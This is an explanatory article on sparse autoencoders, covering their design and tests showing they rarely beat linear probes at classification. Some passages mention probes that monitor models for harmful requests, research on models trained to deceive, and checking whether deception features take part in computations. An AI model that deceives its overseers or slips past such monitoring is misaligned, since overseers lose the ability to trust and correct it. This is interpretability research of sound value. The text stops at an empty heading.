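# Defenses of sparse autoencoders against evidence of weak downstream performance

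## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it expected to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active units from a dictionary of thousands or millions. The SAE learns these units without being told which concepts to look for, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. From 2023 on, SAEs became the leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by how its parts work. Between 2024 and 2026, several studies found that simpler methods matched or beat SAEs on practical tasks, and researchers have since argued about whether those tasks were a good test. How much each result matters depends on what SAEs do and what people hoped to get from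 them.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small model often used in this research, this vector has 512 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

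Most interpretability work assumes that a model represents a property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its usual form, in which two features with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ produce the activation $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. A feature's strength can depend on the text in a complicated way, but the activation is a weighted sum of the feature directions. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

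In language models, a feature rarely has a neuron (a single axis of the space) to itself, which makes the models harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists polysemanticity as a pervasive problem in the newest models.

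The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks where they had made up the features themselves and so knew the right answer. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and so interfere little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same two conditions for superposition,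 sparsity and tolerance for some interference, and infers that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real language models.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model without superposition, but gave up because even then, a model can have a lower loss when a neuron responds to several features instead of one. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it switches on for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Bricken and colleagues therefore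 left the language model as it was and looked for its features after training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does that looking. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ and computes one number for each of $M$ units, called latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$W_{enc}$ is a matrix with one row per latent, $b_{dec}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent in effect measures how well the activation matches its own pattern and stays at zero unless the match is good enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one per latent, each of length 1:

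$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large set of activations (8 billion of them in Bricken and colleagues' case):

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. The directions must keep length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

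The penalty makes the problem solvable. Working out $M$ strengths from only $n$ numbers generally has no unique answer, but it can have one when nearly all the strengths are zero, as the superposition hypothesis describes. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder over more powerful algorithms partly because it resembles a layer of the language model, and they worried that a stronger method might find features the model cannot use.

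A feature is a property the model is thought to represent. A latent is a unit the SAE learns in training, and it may capture a feature well, badly or not at all.

In a small example with invented numbers, the activation is $x = (3.4,\ 3.7,\ 2.0)$ and the SAE has five latents, more than the activation's three dimensions. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent's encoder pattern equals its decoder direction, and $b_{dec}$ is zero. The match between the activation and an encoder pattern is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

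| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | ReLU, offset −1 | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.52 | 0 | 0 |

With the ReLU encoder, latents 1 and 2 are active at 4 and 1, so the rebuilt vector is $4 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 \times (0, 0, 1) = (2.4,\ 3.2,\ 1.0)$. The error is $(1.0,\ 0.5,\ 1.0)$, which gives a squared error of 2.25. The right two latents are on, but both are too weak. If they had kept their full strengths of 5 and 2, the rebuilt vector would have been $(3,\ 4,\ 2)$ and the squared error only 0.25.

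The L1 penalty causes this. With $\lambda = 2$, the weak copy has a total loss of $2.25 + 2 \times 5 = 12.25$ and the accurate copy has $0.25 + 2 \times 7 = 14.25$, so training favours the weak copy. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this effect shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. To fix it, they separate deciding whether a latent is on from estimating how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the first step. In their tests, this removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

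They also showed that their design amounts to a different activation function, JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and passes the full value above it, as in the last column of the table. TopK, another common variant, drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest values on each token. With $K = 2$, it would give the same result here as JumpReLU. Most SAEs in the later disputes are one of these two kinds, so those disputes are mostly not about shrinkage.

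Even the better version leaves the error $(0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$, which is half of latent 3's direction. If latent 3 stands for a real feature, that feature was weakly present and the threshold removed it. The reconstruction error of a real SAE, also called dark matter, may also contain information the model uses.

Three numbers describe most SAEs. Width is the number of latents. L0 is the average number active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared error summed over many tokens, divided by the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. In the toy example, if we take the mean as zero, it is $0.25 / 29.25$ (a little under 1 percent) for JumpReLU and about 8 percent for ReLU. A related measure, loss recovered, is based on how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. One SAE used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders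 Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

None of these numbers measures whether the latents match the model's features. Outside toy models, nobody has a list of the true features to compare the latents against, and much of the later disagreement comes from not having such a list.

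### How a latent gets its name

Training yields directions without labels. A person can label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, but this is impractical for thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model instead, a method called auto-interpretation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description. A language model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

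The first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list from an early layer of Pythia-70M give a fair idea of how well the latents could be described. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a latent for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. One labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description was useless for predicting when it activated. On average, SAE latents in the early layers scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The lead shrank deeper in the model. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring might be partly responsible, since latents near the output are often easier to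 explain by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them.

They also tested how latents affect the model's output. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the main change was that the model gave less probability to an "s" coming next, as one would expect of a latent that helps to write "let's". This sort of evidence supports a latent's name better than reading examples does, though it takes more work to get.

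### Probes

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use a more direct method, a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labeled activations. For a concept such as "this request is harmful", the researcher collects examples with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weight for each entry of the activation vector, usually by logistic regression. The weighted sum then determines the estimated probability that the concept is present.

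A sparse SAE probe is a classifier trained on a small number of SAE latents instead of on raw activations. To choose the latents, Kantamneni and colleagues computed each one's average activation on the positive and on the negative training examples and kept the $k$ with the largest difference. They then fitted a logistic regression on the activations of those $k$ latents. They used $k = 16$ when they wanted a probe that a person could read and $k = 128$ when they wanted accuracy.

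The usual score for either kind is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

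A good probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but not that the model has a feature for that concept. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes an image model that has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before. A linear probe on the earlier layer will find an excellent "dog detector" by adding up those detectors, although nothing in that layer is best understood as a dog-head feature. The difference doesn't matter for detecting dogs, but it is central to studying how the model recognises them.

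### What researchers hoped for

In a 2025 exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed three things people in the field wanted from SAEs: finding "unknown unknowns", representing concepts crisply, and ideally decomposing activations completely. The exchange followed a post in which Nanda's team reported disappointing results from its own tests of SAEs and said it would put less effort into them.

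Discovery is the least demanding use of an SAE, which has to turn up concepts that nobody had thought to search for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that these concepts can be ordinary. A researcher studying why people click on headlines knows what surprise is, but may not have guessed that it makes people click. An SAE with many useless latents can still be used for discovery if another latent reveals such a concept. It also has to beat methods that find the same concepts with fewer resources.

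Crispness requires each latent to be active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise. The apostrophe latent is active almost only on apostrophes, but it misses many of them, and Cunningham and colleagues found other latents covering the ones in words like "don't" and "we'll". Later work found the same problem on a larger scale and called it feature splitting and feature absorption. Crispness is also why the DeepMind team expected sparse SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar data. If a few latents stood for the relevant concepts, a probe limited to them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training set than one that can use the whole activation.

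Completeness means that the dictionary's latents should together account for everything in the activation, with nothing important left in the error. The most ambitious plan for SAEs, which Marks and others call enumerative safety, depends on this. The idea is that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check the list for dangerous ones and so make claims about everything the model might do, including things no test had prompted. Elhage and colleagues compared such a list to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of logic. They also argued that a capable model has to represent deception in order to understand the world, so researchers should try to show that the deception features take no part in certain computations, rather than that the model has no such features. That requires a map of how features interact as well as the list. Olah, who contributed to both texts,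 called the plan "vague" and "highly speculative".

A complete catalogue of a model's features also requires a stronger assumption than the rest of SAE research does. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of DeepMind's interpretability team, separates the weak claim that models represent many things as directions, which has good evidence, from the strong claim that they represent everything that way. A complete catalogue requires the strong claim, and also requires every direction to mean something to a person. The essay's counterexample is a counter inside a program's loop, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. A list of readable features would either miss such a counter or give it a misleading name.

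The findings since 2024 therefore undermine some hopes for SAEs much more than others. An SAE that leaves part of every activation unexplained fails at completeness, and so at enumerative safety, because the unexplained part could contain the feature one most wants to find. It can still be good at discovery. Split and absorbed concepts count mainly against crispness, but also against any list of features in which an inactive latent is treated as proof that its concept is absent. It is less clear which hopes are undermined when SAEs lose to linear probes. Nanda took this result as evidence against crispness and completeness, while Marks denied that the experiment tested either.

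Marks conceded that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety "probably do have a big update to make", but he had not been one of them. He had treated SAEs as "fancy clustering", loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Nanda still thought discovery was promising, though he called it "a weaker claim alone".

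## What did the tests against linear probes find?

Most tests of SAEs against simpler methods have used classification, because its scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a latent means. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in February 2025. Earlier work had mostly ranked SAEs by how well they rebuild activations, but Kantamneni's group argued that this score is easy to optimise and may have little to do with understanding a model. So they looked for a practical task that would be hard to fake, and chose one where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should work better on poor data.

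### 113 datasets and a "quiver of arrows"

The group collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a piece of code is in Python, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran every text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on that model.

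Five baseline methods used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used only logistic regression, on 16 or 128 selected latents.

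With this many methods, a researcher can easily get a false win for SAEs by training a large number of SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data. To avoid this, the group imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data, and called the procedure the quiver of arrows. From a set of methods $P$, the researcher picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and records that method's AUROC on the test data. The researcher then repeats this with a larger set $P'$, which contains the same baselines plus the SAE probes. The value of having SAEs is the difference

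$$\mathrm{AUROC}^{test}_{P'} - \mathrm{AUROC}^{test}_{P}$$

This difference can be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logistic regression scores 0.93 on the validation data and 0.92 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. A researcher who has both and chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe, which scores 0.02 lower on the test data.

Each extra probe in the set adds another chance of a lucky validation score, so the procedure puts SAEs at a small disadvantage, as the group acknowledged. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse. A smaller bias favored SAEs, because the group had looked at test scores when choosing which SAEs to use.

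With plentiful, balanced data (up to 1,024 training examples), the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This didn't surprise the group, since an ordinary probe already works well when it has enough good data.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

The researchers expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor. To test this, they trained on as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent to create class imbalance, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random to simulate label noise.

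SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any setting. The "quiver of arrows" procedure, which picks a probing method by its validation score, chose SAE probes more often, on up to 40 datasets, but this was partly an artefact when data was scarce. Many methods reach a perfect validation score with only a handful of examples, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAEs. Label noise also corrupts the validation data that the procedure relies on, so that test instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe of 128 latents. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average.

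The choice of SAE made little difference. Width hardly mattered, a higher L0 helped, and newer SAE designs performed slightly better, though the gain was not statistically significant. The group repeated the tests with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, using TopK SAEs from another public collection. On that model, SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets, but not on average.

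### The "living room" latent

If latents are crisp, SAE probes should have an advantage on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different source than the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed eight tests of this. Three changed the language of the text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were existing, harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task. Logistic regression on raw activations generally handled these changes better than the SAE probe did.

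They considered two possible explanations: the SAE probe might be using latents that were only accidentally connected with the concept, or sensible latents that stopped working on the new data. To test the first, they took three tasks where the SAE probe did badly and had one language model describe the top eight latents for each. Another language model ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the group dropped the least relevant latents. Cutting eight latents down to one raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to the new data, so accidental latents were not the main problem.

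One of the three tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", which alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French version of the task. When the group translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not activate at all on the French one. A latent for laboratory equipment, last in the ranking, did about as well on the French test, at 0.65.

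The description was accurate for the English examples, but it made the latent sound more general than it was. The experiment doesn't show whether the SAE failed to learn a general concept or correctly learned an English-only feature of the model. Either way, someone who relied on the latent because of its description would have missed the French examples.

### Reading the whole prompt

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier one from Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAEs had a slight advantage in sorting harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

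Much of the latents' advantage came from how they handled long prompts. A probe on the last token works well only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that point. Max-pooling avoids this problem by taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other datasets. On the synthetic datasets, max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", raw activations slightly beat latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models. Classifiers using only the last token also did better there than max-pooled ones, possibly because max-pooling gives a classifier about a hundred times more active latents per prompt and so more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

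The classifier on SAE latents had a larger lead on prompts translated into other languages or put into computer encodings such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" test had the opposite result. The two tests used different models, SAE training data, numbers of latents available to the classifier, and pooling, and any of these differences could be the cause. Anthropic's SAE was also trained on a large extra share of biology text, which would tend to give it better latents for this subject.

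Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two reasons why SAEs had done better in Anthropic's test than in theirs. The first was that Anthropic's single task could have been one of the few where SAEs win, though they couldn't check this without the data. They also thought Anthropic's baseline was too weak, because it max-pooled the raw activations in the same way as the latents, taking the highest value of each entry separately. This makes sense for latents, since each one may stand for a concept, but a single entry of a raw activation usually has no particular meaning, so its highest value isn't very informative.

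They built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to look at. It has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. If $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, the probe's output is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token for the concept, as an ordinary linear probe does. The vector $q$ sets the weights $a_t$, which are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the token scores. Bricken's group had suggested attention-based pooling as a next step for both latents and raw activations.

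SAE probes on the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat the same baselines on 19.6 percent. When Kantamneni's group added attention-pooled probes to the baselines, and let both sides choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE share fell to 8.7 percent. They describe the sample as 60 randomly chosen datasets, but their detailed results list 46, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. Here are the AUROCs for five of them:

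| Task | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place names in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

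On hate speech, the SAE probe with max-pooling clearly outperforms the last-token baseline, but the attention-pooled probe outperforms both. On physical common sense, max-pooling makes the SAE probe worse. The SAE probe still performs best on digestive diseases, although every method does poorly there.

SAEs look worse by win rate than by score. On 21 of the 46 datasets, logistic regression on the last token already had an AUROC of 0.99 or more, so SAEs had almost no room to improve on it. SAE probes often scored within a few hundredths of the baseline, which may be good enough for someone who also wants a probe built from interpretable features. But the group was testing whether SAEs improve accuracy beyond the methods researchers already have, and on these tasks they very rarely did.

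Another group had reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes pooled over tokens, used every latent, and recorded only whether each latent was on or off. Kantamneni's group pointed out that this comparison included only single-token baselines. In their own tests, on-off probes did worse than ordinary SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees that the choice of baseline explains part of the apparent advantage of pooled SAEs. It also warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also differ in their choice of latents and classifiers.

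### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published the post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team closely studied one task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model has harmful intent. Like Kantamneni's group, with which it shared two members, the team expected SAEs to do best on OOD data.

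They trained the probes on harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and took the OOD examples from different sources. To make the task harder, they added disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a quoted harmful text. The OOD set used kinds of disguise that the training set did not. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

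A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The team had not expected it to do so well and suggested that developers could already use such probes to monitor their models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

The best single latent did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training data. An SAE probe using 5 to 20 latents, depending on how close a fit is required, was nearly perfect on in-distribution data. However, its performance fell more than the linear probe's on out-of-distribution data, whereas the team had predicted it would fall less.

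The DeepMind team checked whether its SAEs were simply unsuited to the task. The original SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on the model's replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter in conversation. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

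They also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations, with no limit on the number of latents. If these had matched the probe on the original activations, the fault would have lain in restricting the probe to a few latents. They did worse, and by how much depended on the data. The numbers below are the AUROC lost by using the rebuilt activations:

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | OOD data |
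|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Leaving out the reconstruction error barely reduces performance on familiar data, but the drop is more than fifteen times larger on out-of-distribution data, even after finetuning. So the error contained information that helps recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar requests, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown that it was missing. This counts against completeness as well as crispness.

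The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could not have beaten it by any visible margin. The team had said beforehand that coming close would also count in SAEs' favour, provided the SAE probe worked in a meaningfully different way. The SAEs did help the team find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team removed these before the test, which probably made the linear probe more robust too.

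### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They speculated that the field had put too much into SAEs, but they did not tell other researchers to stop.

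The team's own experiment would not have been enough to change their plans. They also cited Kantamneni's results and two other studies, one in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model and one in which they did poorly at steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. The team was also concerned by how few clear successes there were. Most of those that included a fair comparison involved narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They admitted that failure on any one task proves little, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs.

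They still recommended keeping SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring strange, unexplained behaviour and for finding faults in datasets. For people who need an SAE for a chat model, they advised finetuning an existing one on some chat data. They wanted future research to focus less on improving reconstruction at a fixed number of active latents and more on why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. They also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs, even if quality suffers somewhat.

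### Later comparisons

Kantamneni's group had hoped that someone would repeat the test where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial activations that researchers build from features they choose. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974 across the 4,096 most common features. Logistic regression has an advantage because it is trained on the correct labels for each feature. But the concepts in this test are the true features by construction, so a mismatch between human categories and the model's categories cannot explain the gap. The paper attributes it to a limitation of current SAEs.

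The gap also appears in models that process images. *SwordBench* (2026) compared classifiers on pictures of faces and skin lesions. Plain linear methods did about as well as more complex ones. Logistic regression on SAE latents did worse, and significantly worse in many comparisons on skin lesions.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers for malicious prompts, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Such classifiers can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is malicious, and the paper found that SAE latents were susceptible to this too. This weakens the original argument for sparse probes, since a dataset's incidental features can have their own latents.

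The clearest result in favor of SAEs is in Goodfire's 2025 *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. The developers could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained on synthetic ones and tested on real ones. Probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and their performance dropped much less from synthetic to real messages. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire works on interpretability commercially, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its researchers said they were surprised that the SAE probes did better and discussed at some length why they might have.

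The Goodfire researchers thought the change from synthetic to real data might be larger than the changes in earlier tests. Their task also labelled individual tokens, whereas the earlier ones labelled whole prompts. Their SAE was fairly narrow, with 32,768 latents, and they suspected that wider SAEs split concepts too finely for classifiers to generalise from small training sets. Kantamneni's finding that width hardly matters is some evidence against this, though it comes from tests on familiar data. The classifiers differed from those in the earlier studies too. The best one for latents was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the best one for raw activations was XGBoost, so the comparison was not between sparse and dense linear probes.

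The advantage also had limits. A smaller language model that the developers had finetuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat the probes when covering half of those tokens was enough. Goodfire also compared languages, using the synthetic data and somewhat different SAEs. SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English, but not in English alone, the language of most of the earlier tests.

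## Would a perfect sparse autoencoder have won those tests?

An SAE probe can lose to a linear probe either because the SAE decomposed the activations badly or because a good decomposition doesn't help with that task. In their 2025 exchange, Nanda took the losses as evidence of bad decomposition. Marks replied that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not have produced sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary probes.

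### What the prediction assumed

DeepMind's prediction that SAE probes would do better on OOD data rested on three assumptions: the latents match the model's concepts, the label depends on only a few of those concepts, and a classifier that uses only a few sensible concepts generalises better than one that can use everything. The prediction failed, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

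Marks thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. That hypothesis could be false even if SAEs decompose activations perfectly. He found the arguments for it fairly weak, though he thought it might have been true and was glad someone had checked. His objection applies only to experiments that use the SAE just to restrict a probe to a few latents.

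The researchers who ran the tests had similar doubts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that even the model's true representations might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data. In their account, a probe can learn noise peculiar to its training examples, spurious patterns that hold only for data from that source, and a true signal that holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on new examples from the familiar source, so noise didn't explain the OOD gap. The gap therefore came from how much each probe relied on spurious patterns, and a perfect SAE would have clean latents for those too.

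### How a perfect SAE could lose

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that SAEs are nearly linear, so a probe on a few latents can compute only some of the functions available to a linear probe. This is almost exactly right for a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a cut-off. It ranks examples as a linear probe with the same weights would, except that all examples below the cut-off tie. Such a latent can outperform a linear probe mainly when training gives the probe worse weights.

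A sparse probe also does badly when a label depends on many concepts at once. Suppose a label depends on the sum $s = z_1 + \dots + z_{100}$ of 100 independent features, each with variance 1, and the SAE has a perfect latent for every one. The sum has variance 100. A probe with 16 latents can account for only 16 of the 100 terms, so it captures 16 percent of the variance, and its correlation with $s$ is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$. If the features follow bell curves and the label is "yes" whenever $s$ is above average, a correlation of $\rho$ gives

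$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which is about 0.68 here. A linear probe on the raw activation can use all 100 directions and come close to 1, as long as the directions interfere little with one another.

This example seems not to fit harmful intent, because DeepMind's SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data with only 5 to 20 latents. But features in real text tend to occur together. Suppose that in the training data every pair of the 100 features has a correlation of $c = 0.5$. Sixteen latents can then stand in for the other 84:

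$$\rho^2 = 0.16 \times \frac{1 + 99c}{1 + 15c} \approx 0.95$$

The correlation with $s$ is now about 0.975 and the AUROC about 0.98. If the features are independent in the new data, the same probe's AUROC drops back to 0.68, while a linear probe that has learned equal weights for all 100 features is unaffected. So a perfect SAE could produce the pattern DeepMind saw, with excellent results on familiar data and a drop on unfamiliar data. This explanation fits Kantamneni's larger probes less well, since their 128 latents could have covered all 100 features.

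The choice of layer may also have hurt the SAE probes. Both groups probed at layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the baselines did best there. Commenters objected that a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer and with many at another. At an unsuitable layer, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related directions, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't. A fairer test would let the researcher choose the layer as well as the method.

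Finally, the model's concept may differ slightly from the dataset's. The same commenter imagined a model whose concept of harmful intent has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's. Under the assumptions of the formula above, a perfect latent for the model's concept would have an AUROC of about 0.987, while a linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels could score higher by fitting those labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a request, where the model's own concept would be more useful.

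### How a perfect decomposition could win

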